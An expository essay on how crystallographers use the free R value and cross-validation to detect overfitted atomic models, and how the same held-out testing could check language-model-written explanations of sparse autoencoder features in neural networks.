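# The free R value of crystallography as a template for testing explanations of neural network features

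## Crystal structures, neural network features and overfitting

The free R value is a statistic that crystallographers use to check an atomic model of a molecule. They set some of their measurements aside before fitting the model, then test how well the model predicts them. If the model agrees closely with the fitted data but poorly with the rest, it has partly fitted noise.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have a similar difficulty. They often pick out a recurring pattern in a network's internal numbers, collect passages of text in which the pattern is strong, and have a language model describe in a sentence what the passages have in common. The sentence may fit those passages and few others. Whether the crystallographers' check can expose such a sentence depends on how similar the two situations are.

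### From a crystal to an atomic model

The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, held 247,287 entries at the end of 2025, according to RCSB PDB, its US data centre. X-ray crystallography produced 200,520 of them, about four in five, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*.

In the experiment, as RCSB PDB's *Methods for Determining Structure* describes it, researchers grow a crystal from purified protein, in which very many copies of the molecule line up in a repeating pattern. They then place the crystal in an intense beam of X-rays. The crystal scatters the beam in particular directions, and a detector records an array of spots. Crystallographers call each spot a reflection because it behaves as if a set of parallel planes in the crystal had reflected the beam. Three whole numbers, *h*, *k* and *l*, identify each set of planes.

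The scattered wave behind each reflection has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where its crests fall relative to those of the other waves). The detector measures only intensity. Taylor (2010), in *Introduction to phasing*, explains that the amplitude is proportional to the square root of the intensity, so the amplitudes are available, but the experiment loses the phases. In a light microscope this does not matter, since a lens recombines the scattered waves into an image. There are no lenses for hard X-rays, as *Facing the phase problem* points out, and crystallographers have to do the recombining by calculation:

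ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F(hkl)| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − α(hkl)]

Here ρ is the density of electrons at a point in the crystal's smallest repeating unit, V is the volume of that unit, |F(hkl)| is the amplitude of a reflection and α(hkl) is its phase. The sum runs over all reflections. Atoms are located where the density is high, so a complete set of amplitudes and phases would give a map of the molecule. To show how much is lost without the phases, Taylor uses a picture by the crystallographer Kevin Cowtan, in which a map computed with the amplitudes from a duck and the phases from a cat looks like a cat.

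Phases therefore have to come from some prior knowledge of the structure. If the structure of a similar protein is known, crystallographers can place that protein in the new crystal by computer and use its phases. Taylor writes that, as a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share more than 25% of their sequence. Another method is to soak heavy atoms such as mercury into the crystal and work out the phases from the changes in intensity. Researchers then build an atomic model into the first map, which is usually imperfect, and improve the model.

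Calculating the reflections from the model requires no such guesswork. Each atom contributes a wave whose size depends on the element and whose phase depends on the atom's position. A fixed formula, set out in *Completion of partial structures using Patterson maps with the CrysFormer machine-learning model*, adds up these waves to give an amplitude and phase for every reflection. The computed amplitudes can then be compared with the measured ones.

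Refinement is the adjustment of the atomic model to bring the two sets of amplitudes together. The measurements alone are seldom enough for this. Ginn (2021), in *Vagabond*, counts at least four adjustable numbers per atom in the usual description: three coordinates, and a "B factor" that blurs the atom's position to allow for movement. A protein of 2,000 atoms then has 8,000 of them, and a crystal that diffracts weakly may supply too few reflections to settle them all. Refinement programs make up the shortage with chemistry. According to Steiner and Tucker (2017), in *Keep it together*, they minimise a total of the form

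f(total) = f(geometry) + w · f(X-ray)

where f(X-ray) measures the disagreement with the diffraction data, f(geometry) measures how far bond lengths, angles and similar quantities stray from their expected values, and w sets the balance. For a bond, the penalty grows with the square of the gap between its length in the model and its ideal length, and it grows faster for bonds whose lengths vary little in nature. For proteins, the major programs take the ideal values from a library that Engh and Huber compiled in 1991 from the crystal structures of small molecules. Such restraints work like additional observations, and they reduce the danger of fitting noise, as *Improved chemistry restraints for crystallographic refinement by integrating the Amber force* notes.

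Refinement can greatly change the apparent quality of a model. This quality is usually measured by the R value, which is the total mismatch between measured and computed amplitudes divided by the total measured amplitude. Ginn gives typical values of 35–40% for a model that starts from a similar protein, and 20–25% after refinement and some rebuilding by hand.

RCSB PDB's *R-value and R-free* warns that the electron density map depends on the atomic model as well as on the data, since the phases come from the model. An atom in the wrong place affects the phases, which can then produce density around that same wrong place. Checking the atom against the map can therefore be circular, because the density may partly reflect the earlier mistake.

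### From text to features and their explanations

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token. In a transformer, the usual design, the list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the list as a running sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed. These numbers are the network's activations. Researchers can read them all exactly, so there is no counterpart to the lost phases in crystallography, but they don't know what the activations mean.

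A single unit, or neuron, often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. According to Barez and colleagues, this finding is part of the reason the field moved from looking for meaning in neurons to looking for it in features. Here, a feature is something proposed as a meaningful variable, either a direction in the space of activations (a weighted combination of many units) or a learned unit that stands for such a direction.

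Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to find candidate features. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, it takes a list of activations a and computes

s = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂s + b₂

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of s is the activation of one feature, and â is the attempt to rebuild a from those features. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make the quantity

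‖a − â‖² + λ‖s‖₁

small. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations, so that the autoencoder pays for every feature it switches on, at a price set by λ. The dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. For each token most entries of s are zero, and a handful are not.

Nothing in this training gives a feature a name. Suppose, as an invented example, that one feature in such a dictionary is strongly active in these three passages:

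- "The defendant must file an answer within 21 days of service."
- "An appeal must reach the registry no later than 30 June."
- "Claims brought more than six years after the breach are out of time."

A person would probably label this feature "legal deadlines". Because there are tens of thousands of features, people use a language model, called the explainer, to explain them. The explainer receives the passages, usually with the feature's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, in this case "references to legal deadlines".

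A crystallographer can calculate amplitudes from a model with a formula, but no formula gives activations from an explanation such as "references to legal deadlines", so another language model, the scorer, is used to test the explanation. The scorer is given the explanation and some text, but not the true activations, and predicts where the feature will be active. The closer its predictions are to the true activations, the higher the explanation's score.

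*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses an early version of this test. It takes the 20 text fragments with the highest activations and shows five of them to the explainer, GPT-4. The scorer, GPT-3.5, then uses GPT-4's explanation to predict the activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. Using only random fragments would have been better with a larger sample, but the test covered just 640 tokens per feature, and only the most common features would probably be strongly active in so little random text.

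*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the two stages further by drawing the passages for writing explanations and the passages for testing them from different articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each collection. The explainer receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of activations, so its examples include weak responses. The scorer receives up to 50 active passages and 50 inactive ones. Holding back test passages is thus already normal practice in interpretability.

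### Overfitting

A few noisy measurements show why some data should be held back. A spring stretches by 10 mm for every weight hung on it. Someone measures the stretch with zero to four weights, using a ruler that is off by 1 mm each time, and writes down 1, 9, 21, 29 and 41 mm. The best straight line misses these readings by about 1 mm on average. A curve with five adjustable numbers (a polynomial of degree four) passes through all five exactly.

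The curve fits the original readings more closely than the line does. The same person then tries half a weight and three and a half weights, and reads 6 mm and 34 mm. The line misses these new readings by 1.0 mm on average, about as much as before, while the curve misses them by 1.6 mm. The curve had matched the ruler's errors as well as the spring's behaviour, and the new readings had different errors.

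This is overfitting, which means matching accidents of the fitted data, so that agreement is worse on comparable new data. The new data must be comparable because a fit can also fail when conditions change. With forty weights, the spring might bend out of shape, and the straight line would fail badly without having overfitted anything. The working set is the data used for fitting, and the test set is data kept out of the fitting and used only to check it. For the free R value, the test set is typically around a tenth of the reflections.

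The risk of overfitting is clear in crystallography, because every measured amplitude contains some error and refinement can adjust thousands of coordinates and B factors to fit it. An explanation of a neural network feature, such as "references to legal deadlines", has no coordinates to adjust. Could it still match the passages that suggested it and fail on others?

It could, because the explainer chooses among a very large number of possible sentences, and several of them fit the same few passages. Suppose the collection of text contained many court documents, so that the strongest examples all happened to be legal. Suppose also that the feature in fact responds to any time limit that someone has to meet. The results might then look like this, on an invented scale from 0 to 10:

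| Passage | Shown to the explainer? | Highest activation | Prediction from "legal deadlines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| File an answer within 21 days of service | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| Appeal no later than 30 June | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Claims after six years are out of time | Yes | 7 | 8 |
| The tenant must give notice by 1 March | No | 8 | 9 |
| Return the library book within 21 days | No | 8 | 1 |
| Essays handed in after noon on Friday lose ten marks | No | 7 | 1 |
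| The court sat for three days in Leeds | No | 0 | 0 |

The predictions are off by an average of 0.3 on the passages the explainer saw and 3.5 on the others. The explanation fit the legal setting, which was an accident of the sample, much like the ruler's errors. If all the new passages had also come from court documents, they would not have revealed the mistake.

An explanation can also be too broad. For example, the feature might not activate on deadlines that come without a date or a number, as in "the limitation period has expired". Reading more passages that activate the feature would not reveal this, because the counterexamples are passages where it is inactive. *DECODE* (2026) collects 20 activating examples for each feature and notes that they give a reader an idea of what the feature responds to, but cannot show that the explanation fits those passages and not others. To test that,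 *DECODE* adds randomly chosen passages in which the feature is inactive.

It is harder to say how often real explanations fail in these ways. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much scores depend on which activating examples a researcher draws. They repeatedly drew examples from one collection of text, aiming for about 250 active features in each experiment, and measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. The share would be 1 if every feature kept its score from draw to draw. It never rose above 0.35 on two language models and four kinds of score, and it was about zero for the score that compares predicted with actual activations token by token.

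Overfitted explanations would produce this kind of instability, but so would testing on too few passages, even if every explanation were correct. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the explanations stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the testing. This evidence is not conclusive, because an automatic measure of similarity may treat "legal deadlines" and "deadlines of any kind" as nearly the same phrase, although only the second predicts a response to the library book.

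## How crystallographers compute and use the free R value

Until the early 1990s, crystallographers judged a refined model largely by its ordinary R value. Kleywegt (2006), in *Model versus experimental data*, recalls that they generally took a value below 0.25 as a sign that a model was essentially correct. The formula is

R = Σ | |F_obs| − k|F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

where |F_obs| is a measured amplitude, |F_calc| is the amplitude computed from the model, and k is a factor that puts the two on the same scale. A perfect match gives 0. Lecture slides from Berkeley Lab put the expected value for a random model at about 0.59.

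The trouble is that R is calculated from the same reflections that refinement has just fitted. Refinement programs minimise a quantity similar to R, such as the sum of the squared differences between measured and computed amplitudes. If a crystallographer gives the program more numbers to adjust, for example by describing each atom's movement with six numbers instead of one B factor, some values of the new numbers will reproduce the old model, so the best achievable fit cannot get worse. It will nearly always get better, because the extra numbers can match errors in the measurements.

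Kleywegt writes that crystallographers can lower R "essentially arbitrarily" in this way. They can also lower it by leaving out weak reflections or those that carry the finest detail, or by loosening the restraints on the geometry. These steps can all lower R without moving any atom closer to its true position.

One remedy is to test whether R has fallen by more than the extra parameters would explain. Hamilton published such a test in 1965. According to Kleywegt, it is difficult to apply to proteins because the restraints tie the parameters together and it is hard to tell how many are really free to vary.

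### Brünger's proposal

The crystallographer Axel Brünger suggested a different remedy. In *Free R value* (1992), he borrowed cross-validation, the statisticians' name for testing a model on held-out data. He noted that crystallographers had recently refined several incorrect models to fairly good R values, in spite of the chemical restraints. His new statistic has the same form as the old one, but the sums run only over the test set T:

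R-free = Σ(T) | |F_obs| − k|F_calc| | / Σ(T) |F_obs|

A calculation with six invented reflections shows the difference. The amplitudes are already on the same scale, so k is 1.

| Set | Measured amplitude | Computed amplitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Working | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Working | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Working | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Test | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Test | 50 | 62 | 12 |

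For the working set, the differences add up to 14 and the amplitudes to 280, so R is 14/280 = 0.05. For the test set, they add up to 27 and 140, so the free R value is 27/140 = 0.19. If the two test reflections had been part of the fit, refinement would have shifted the atoms to reduce their differences of 15 and 12, and the discrepancy that signaled a problem would have disappeared.

### Refining with a test set

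Before refinement begins, the crystallographer has a program pick 5 to 10% of the reflections at random and flag them. Xplor-NIH's *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of a refinement program, recommends 10%. The program writes the flags into a new file of reflections, and the crystallographer should use that file for every later run. From then on the program minimises

Σ(A) (|F_obs| − k|F_calc|)²

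over the working set A only, and prints both R values as it goes along.

The free R value normally falls during a successful refinement, even though no step of the calculation aims to lower it. This happens because every atom contributes to every reflection. When an atom moves closer to its true position, the computed amplitudes tend to improve across the whole diffraction pattern, including the test set. When it moves merely to match the errors in some working reflections, there is no reason for the test reflections to improve, since their errors are different. (Symmetry within a crystal can make some test reflections near-copies of working ones, and then this reasoning fails.)

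Crystallographers also use the free R value to make choices along the way. One choice is the weight w that balances the diffraction data against the geometric restraints. A crystallographer can refine the same model with several weights and compare the results, which might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Weight on the diffraction data | R | Free R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
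| Medium | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| High | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The ordinary R value is lowest at the high weight, which lets the atoms stray from sensible geometry to match noise. The free R value is lowest at the medium weight. The gap between the two values is smallest at the low weight, but it would be a mistake to choose the weight by the gap, because the low-weight model predicts the test reflections less well than the medium-weight one. Pražnikar and Turk (2014), in *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures*, report a real case. When they held bond lengths more tightly to their ideal values, the gap shrank, but the ordinary R value and the phase errors grew.

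Crystallographers also choose how much detail to put into the model. Protein crystals contain a lot of water, and a crystallographer can nearly always lower R by placing another water molecule on a weak peak in the electron density. According to Xplor-NIH's manual, if the free R value rises after such an addition, the phases have become worse. Brunger, Adams and Rice (2006), in *Cross validation*, recommend the same check before allowing copies of a molecule in one crystal to differ, or before modelling several conformations at once.

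*Uncovering Protein Ensembles* (2024) applies this check on a larger scale, testing qFit, a program that adds alternative conformations to a protein model, on 144 structures from the Protein Data Bank. Each deposited structure was first re-refined so that differences from its original refinement would not affect the comparison. qFit lowered the free R value in 109 of the 144 cases, and the median fell from 18.1% to 17.5%. Because qFit adds many parameters, a lower ordinary R value would have been very weak evidence that the model had improved. The free R value could have risen, and it did not improve in the remaining 35 structures.

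Each decision of this kind leaks a little information from the test set into the model, and the problem grows with the number of decisions.

### Evidence that the free R value tracks accuracy

A statistic can resist overfitting and still be a poor guide to whether the atoms are in the right places. Brünger's main evidence for the free R value as such a guide was its high correlation, in his examples, with the accuracy of the model's phases. He pointed out that this was useful because experimental information about phases is usually inaccurate, incomplete or missing. He published a longer paper on the relationship in 1993. In a 1997 review, quoted on a University of Konstanz wiki page, he wrote that the correlation had been high in every test calculation up to then.

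The result matters because circularity in electron density maps can make them seem to confirm a misplaced atom. The test amplitudes are measurements, so the misplaced atom did not affect them. They contain no phases, but misplaced atoms that make the model's phases wrong will generally make its amplitudes wrong too.

Brunger and colleagues describe an experiment on the enzyme penicillopepsin in which following the ordinary R value would lead to exactly the wrong choice. Crystallographers state the resolution of a data set as a distance in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), with smaller distances meaning finer detail. The full data set had a resolution of 1.8 Å, and the error in the atomic positions, estimated from repeated independent refinements, was about 0.2 Å. The experimenters discarded more and more of the fine detail, refined the model again each time, and measured how far its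 atoms had moved from their positions in the original structure.

With every cut in the data, the atoms moved further from their correct positions, but the ordinary R value improved because the same number of parameters had fewer reflections to fit. Two standard formulas for estimating errors in atomic positions gave roughly constant estimates when applied to all the reflections, however bad the model became. When the experimenters applied them to the test reflections alone, the estimates came close to the actual errors and rose as the data got worse.

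A harsher test is to build a model that is certainly wrong. A protein chain has a direction, but in a blurred map it looks like a lumpy tube, so the sequence can be fitted into it backwards. *On vital aid* (Kleywegt, 2009) recounts an accidental case from around 1990, when two groups published models of the small subunit of the plant enzyme RuBisCO and one group had essentially traced the chain backwards.

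In 1995 Kleywegt and his colleague Alwyn Jones deliberately traced a protein backwards through its electron density and refined the result. Kleywegt called the model "insane", yet it reached "cosmetically pleasing" values for both the ordinary R value and the deviations in bond lengths.

Pražnikar and Turk repeated the experiment with an allergen from cherries. They built the chain in reverse and refined it at a resolution of 3 Å, with test sets of 1, 2, 5 and 10% of the reflections. The free R value stayed at around 50% with every test set, about 15 percentage points above the ordinary R value, which was therefore around 35%. A crystallographer might expect an ordinary R value of 35% from a model that is basically right but unfinished. A free R value of 50% is closer to the 59% of a random model, and well above 40%, the level beyond which Brünger advised caution. Pražnikar and Turk add that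 an experienced crystallographer would have noticed the mistake anyway, because the model disagreed with the map in many places and the fold did not suit the sequence.

The reversed chain passed the checks on its bond lengths because the refinement program had imposed good bond lengths on it. Its R value was good because the program had optimized that too. Kleywegt calls such checks "weak", since they only show that the program worked properly, and calls checks against information not used to build the model "strong". The free R value is a strong check, though it has failed to detect some serious errors, and *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* calls it useful but "not foolproof".

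### How large a gap to expect

Even a correct model usually agrees better with the working set than with the test set, because refinement always fits the parameters to some of the noise in the working set. Crystallographers therefore need to know how large a gap this produces when nothing else is wrong.

Suppose that a model has m adjustable numbers, that refinement fits them to f observations, and that the only errors are random ones of typical size σ. Without any fitting, the average squared mismatch would be σ². Fitting m numbers absorbs part of the noise and reduces the mismatch on the fitted data to σ²(f − m)/f. The absorbed noise also pushes the parameters away from their true values, which makes predictions of new data worse, and the average squared mismatch there is σ²(f + m)/f. The square root of the ratio between them is

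expected R-free / R = √[(f + m) / (f − m)]

Tickle, Laskowski and Moss published this result for crystallography in 1998. With 20,000 observations and 4,000 parameters, the ratio is √(24,000/16,000), or 1.22. A sound model with an ordinary R value of 0.18 should have a free R value of about 0.22, so a gap of 0.04 would be no cause for alarm. Kleywegt's advice that the ratio should be close to 1 holds only when the observations greatly outnumber the parameters.

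The curve through the five ruler readings is the extreme case. With five adjustable numbers for five readings, both f − m and the mismatch on the fitted readings were zero, so the ratio has no finite value.

wwPDB's *Data Item _refine_analyze.RG_free_work_ratio*, part of the dictionary that defines the contents of Protein Data Bank files, lists the assumptions. The errors in the data and the model must be random and uncorrelated, the program must weight the observations properly, and the refinement must have converged, meaning that further cycles would no longer change the model. Strictly, the formula also applies to a variant of R that uses weighted squares where the usual one uses absolute differences. When the observed ratio is higher than expected, the refinement may not have finished, or it may have gone on adding detail without improving the model. The ratio alone does not distinguish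 these two cases.

The simple formula also assumes that there are no restraints, and for proteins this is seldom realistic. At 3 Å the cherry allergen had only 4,158 reflections. With so few, f − m would be negative for a protein with 8,000 parameters. For restrained refinement, Tickle and his co-authors replace m with

m − r + D

where r is the number of restraints and D is what the restraints contribute to the remaining mismatch once refinement has converged. The difference r − D is roughly the number of parameters that the restraints take out of play. If 3,000 restraints with a D of 1,000 are added to the example above, the effective number of parameters falls from 4,000 to 2,000, and the expected ratio falls from 1.22 to 1.11.

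*Errors in structural biology are not the exception* (2023) compares this theory with practice by plotting the observed ratio for every Protein Data Bank entry with a resolution better than 4.0 Å. Curves on the plot show the expected ratio for different numbers of independent parameters per atom. This number is low for simple models under tight restraints and high for detailed models under loose restraints. Structures of similar resolution mostly lie close together, but the paper notes outliers in both directions and attributes them to too much refinement in some cases and too little in others.

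All of this requires a value for m, or at least a way to estimate it. An explanation of a neural network feature, such as "references to legal deadlines", has no such value, so there is no equivalent formula for the gap it should show.

### Sampling error and the size of the test set

The free R value also varies with the luck of the draw, because a different random test set would give a somewhat different result. There are two published estimates of its standard deviation for a test set of n reflections. Brünger's 1997 review gives

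R-free / √n

while Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of experimental charge-density refinement strategies*, give

R-free / √(2n)

and credit it to a paper by Tickle and others from 2000. The University of Konstanz page cites the same paper and works out an example: with 1,000 test reflections and a free R value of 31%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. Brünger's formula would make it 1.0. The smaller estimate is what statistical theory predicts for the root-mean-square of n independent errors that follow a bell curve with a common width. Real reflections are less uniform, so it seems prudent to treat the smaller figure as optimistic.

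Neither formula contains the total number of reflections, so the number in the test set matters, not the percentage of the data they make up. The worked example has two test reflections and a free R value of 0.19, for which the formulas give 0.14 and 0.10. The formulas are not meant for such tiny samples, but they show that the gap in the example is not evidence about a real model.

Pražnikar and Turk measured the effect directly in five protein structures with data to 3 Å. For each structure, they drew 31 random test sets at each of four sizes (1, 2, 5 and 10% of the reflections) and ran a refinement with each set. The free R values were most scattered with the 1% sets and least with the 10% sets. For the cherry allergen, the 1% sets had 42 reflections and the 10% sets had 412. At a free R value of 30%, Tickle's formula gives standard deviations of 3.3 and 1.0 percentage points for these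 sizes, so chance alone could make a good model look mediocre with the smallest sets.

These errors matter less when comparing two models on the same test set, because an unrepresentative test set tends to shift both free R values in the same direction. The comparison can still be unreliable when the differences are small. Krause and colleagues study very precise data on how electrons are distributed between atoms, where the R values are low and competing models differ only slightly. They conclude that a single free R value is normally too uncertain to decide between the models.

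Crystallographers use rules of thumb to choose the size of the test set. One from the crystallographer Randy Read, reported on the Konstanz page, is to set aside 10% of the reflections if there are fewer than 10,000, 1,000 reflections if there are between 10,000 and 20,000, and 2,000 if there are more than 40,000. *Adequate size for Free R test set?* (Afonine, 2010) gives the customary practice as 5 or 10%, up to a maximum of 2,000 reflections, and calls these "magic numbers".

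### The cost of withholding data

Crystallographers cannot use the reflections in the test set to position the atoms. According to Xplor-NIH's manual, as the test set grows, the model differs more from the one that all the data would have produced, so the free R value rises. The ordinary R value falls because there are fewer reflections left to fit, and the manual calls this behaviour "paradoxical and misleading".

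Setting aside 2,000 of 100,000 reflections as a test set hardly matters, but small data sets have few to spare. *Refinement of macromolecular structures against neutron data with SHELXL2013* discusses a data set of only 4,783 reflections and states that a proper free R value needs a test set of at least 500, more than a tenth of the total. *A trimethoprim derivative impedes antibiotic resistance evolution* (2021) describes a similar problem with two forms of a bacterial enzyme. Test sets of 5% contained 763 and 512 reflections, too few to keep the free R value stable during refinement, but the researchers feared that larger test sets would degrade the electron density maps.

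Interpretability researchers can spare data more easily than crystallographers can. They can run a language model on as much text as they like and record the activations, so they lose little by holding some passages back, unless the feature is so rare that they struggle to find examples.

#### Complete cross-validation

Both of those studies solved the problem by holding back every reflection in turn. The crystallographer divides the data into k separate test sets and refines the model k times, leaving out a different set each time. Every reflection then has one prediction from a refinement that did not use it, and pooling these predictions gives a single value for the whole data set, called R-complete:

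R-complete = Σ | |F_obs| − k′|F_calc, left out| | / Σ |F_obs|

Here k′ is the scale factor, written with a prime to distinguish it from the number of test sets, and "left out" marks an amplitude computed from the model refined without that reflection. The final model comes from one more refinement against all the data.

The study of the bacterial enzyme used 20 test sets, each with 5% of the reflections. The study with 4,783 reflections used 95 sets of 50 reflections. *Protein structure determination by electron diffraction using a single three-dimensional nanocrystal* (2017) used 500 sets, each with 0.2% of the reflections, and states that R-complete is preferable for datasets with fewer than about 10,000 reflections. With R-complete, each refinement uses nearly all the data, and the error estimate uses every reflection.

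Brünger himself saw the single test set as a compromise between complete cross-validation and what the computers of the time could handle, according to *Complete Cross Validation in Crystallography*, a University of Vienna page that describes software for the method. Luebben and Gruene (2015), in *New method to compute Rcomplete enables maximum likelihood refinement for small datasets*, wrote that the amount of computation required kept R-complete from spreading. But Tim Gruene (2018) later told a mailing list of crystallographers that a decent computer could finish the calculation in a few minutes for data sets of up to about 20,000 reflections, and that it was even possible to leave out one reflection at a time.

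According to the Vienna page, the true value lies about halfway between the ordinary R value, which is too low, and R-complete, which is too high. This fits the formulas for the expected gap, in which fitting lowers the squared mismatch on the working data by σ²m/f and raises it on new data by the same amount.

Unlike a single test set, R-complete combines the predictions of many slightly different models, none of which is the final model. This weakness hardly matters if the separate refinements all arrive at nearly the same structure. The Vienna page warns against shaking up the atoms before each refinement because some runs may then settle into different structures, and a value pooled from different structures is meaningless.

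Some crystallographers shift the atoms because the starting model has usually been fitted to all the reflections already, and they want to remove the influence of the ones now left out. The Xplor-NIH manual suggests simulated annealing for a similar purpose. This procedure moves the atoms as if by heating, then lets them settle slowly. Gruene considers this unnecessary. He thinks refinement without the omitted reflections is enough to remove their influence if it runs until the model stops changing, and he cites the experiments in his paper with Luebben as support.

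#### Free kick refinement

Pražnikar and Turk address another problem with small test sets. Most modern refinement programs use maximum likelihood, which means they look for the model that makes the measured amplitudes most probable. This requires an estimate of the current model's error, because a poor model should not have to match every amplitude closely. The working reflections make the error look smaller than it is, so the programs estimate it from the test set. The test set therefore affects the refinement as well as the final check, and if it contains only 5% of the data, the estimate is unreliable.

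Free kick refinement takes the estimate from the working set and deliberately damages a copy of the model to make the comparison fair:

1. The program compares the model with the working reflections and estimates the typical error in the positions of the atoms.
2. It moves the atoms in a copy of the model in random directions, by distances up to that error. This is the kick.
3. It compares the amplitudes of the kicked copy with the working reflections. The kick has undone the atoms' adjustment to those reflections, so the comparison gives a more realistic estimate of the error.
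4. It uses that estimate to refine the original model, which has not been kicked.

Pražnikar and Turk tested the method on crambin, a small protein whose structure was known in exceptional detail from data to 0.54 Å. They cut the data to 2.0 Å, refined a model against the remaining data, and measured how far its main-chain atoms were from their known positions. With free kick refinement, the typical error was between 0.12 and 0.14 Å for all test set sizes. With the standard method, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.42 Å and was lowest when the test set contained at least 15% of the data. In the five structures with 31 random test sets each, free kick refinement also gave smaller and more consistent phase errors.

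The comparison is good in that it measures error against known structures and does not rely on either R value. The inventors of the method ran it in their own program, on data they had cut to between 2 and 3 Å.

They also propose, more contentiously, keeping a small test set, perhaps 1% of the data, only until it is clear that the structure is basically right, and then returning it to the working set. They argue that strict restraints on geometry and other validation tools now prevent the kind of overfitting that crystallographers faced in 1992. But a crystallographer who wants to know whether the next twenty water molecules belong in the model would still need a test set or R-complete, because reflections that have been returned to the working set can no longer be used to check.

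### Adoption and typical values

The free R value spread quickly. Proteopedia's *Free R*, an article in an online encyclopedia of molecular structures, counts the X-ray entries in the Protein Data Bank that lack one:

| Date of deposition | X-ray entries | Share without a free R value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1990 | 666 | 100% |
| 1991–1995 | 3,209 | 89% |
| 1996–2000 | 8,832 | 21% |
| 2001–2005 | 18,522 | 1.8% |
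| 2006–October 2011 | 35,618 | 0.5% |

Within about ten years of Brünger's paper, almost everyone who deposited a structure reported the free R value. A task force that the Protein Data Bank had convened to review its checks described it as generally considered the most useful overall measure of how well a model agrees with the data (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011, *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank*). Brünger and Tickle were both members of the task force.

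The task force also recommended that the Protein Data Bank show users how each structure ranks against others of similar resolution, because a good value at one resolution can be a poor one at another. Proteopedia gives approximate figures, which it read off a graph in the task force's report:

| Resolution (Å) | Best quarter below | Median | Worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
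| 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 2.5 | 0.245 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3.5 | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A free R value of 0.28 is ordinary at 3.0 Å resolution but puts a structure in the worst quarter at 2.0 Å. Brünger's warning level of 0.40 is far above 0.28, so it will catch a chain traced backwards but not a carelessly built model.

Gaps of several percentage points are common when the data are poor. *Deformable complex network for refining low-resolution X-ray structures* (2015) tests a new refinement method on 16 low-resolution structures and reports an average gap of 5.8 points, smaller than the older methods in the comparison produced.

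However, a small gap between the two R values does not guarantee a good model. Proteopedia mentions a Protein Data Bank entry, 1zff, with a resolution of 0.94 Å, an ordinary R value of 0.428 and a free R value of 0.444. The gap is only 0.016, but the free R value is far above the median of 0.15 at 1.0 Å. Although the model is hardly overfitted, it fits both the working set and the test set poorly.

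## Deciding which claim about the network is being tested

A crystallographer who computes a free R value is testing one thing, the atomic model, against one kind of data. Explaining a neural network feature involves three rounds of fitting:

- Training fits a dictionary of features to the network's activations.
- The explainer fits a sentence, such as "references to legal deadlines", to a few dozen passages in which one feature is active.
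- Researchers who want to know what the feature does fit a claim about its effects to a few interventions, which are experiments that change an activation and record how the network then behaves.

Any one of these can overfit while the others are sound. For example, a dictionary may contain a feature that responds to deadlines of every kind, but the explainer may label it "legal deadlines". Or a sentence may describe exactly when a feature is active, while a researcher is wrong about what the feature does.

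A held-out score is therefore hard to interpret until someone says which of the three it tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a similar general rule. It treats every explanation as a model fitted to records of a network's computation, and argues that researchers should declare which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they would admit, and how they will measure error. In crystallography these would be the amplitudes of the reflections, the chemically reasonable atomic models, and the R value. One failure it describes is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. An example would be citing a dictionary's low reconstruction error as evidence that "legal deadlines" is the right label for one of its features.

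### What overfitting would mean in each case

The most extreme way to overfit a dictionary is to store the training data in it. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, point out that a dictionary as large as the training sample could contain every example as an element, but would probably do badly on new ones.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes an "overfitting dictionary" for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". This dictionary would have a separate feature for every combination of the repeated name, the other name and their order, but no feature for "Mary" in general. With 100 names there are 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 combinations, and many dictionaries are large enough to hold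 that many features. New sentences would not reveal the problem if training had already covered every combination, so some combinations would have to be kept out of the training data and used for the test.

New data can also differ from old data in more than one way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which studies image features, separates unfamiliar inputs that a feature should ignore from unfamiliar concepts that it should detect. A feature that is inactive on most inputs can do well on the ones it should ignore, even if it misses some it should detect.

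The explainer is given far less data than the dictionary is trained on. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained their dictionaries on 8 billion tokens. For each feature, they gave the explainer 40 active passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens in all. To detect an explanation that fits only those 40 passages, a test set needs active passages from other settings, as in the deadline example, and inactive passages, preferably some that resemble the active ones.

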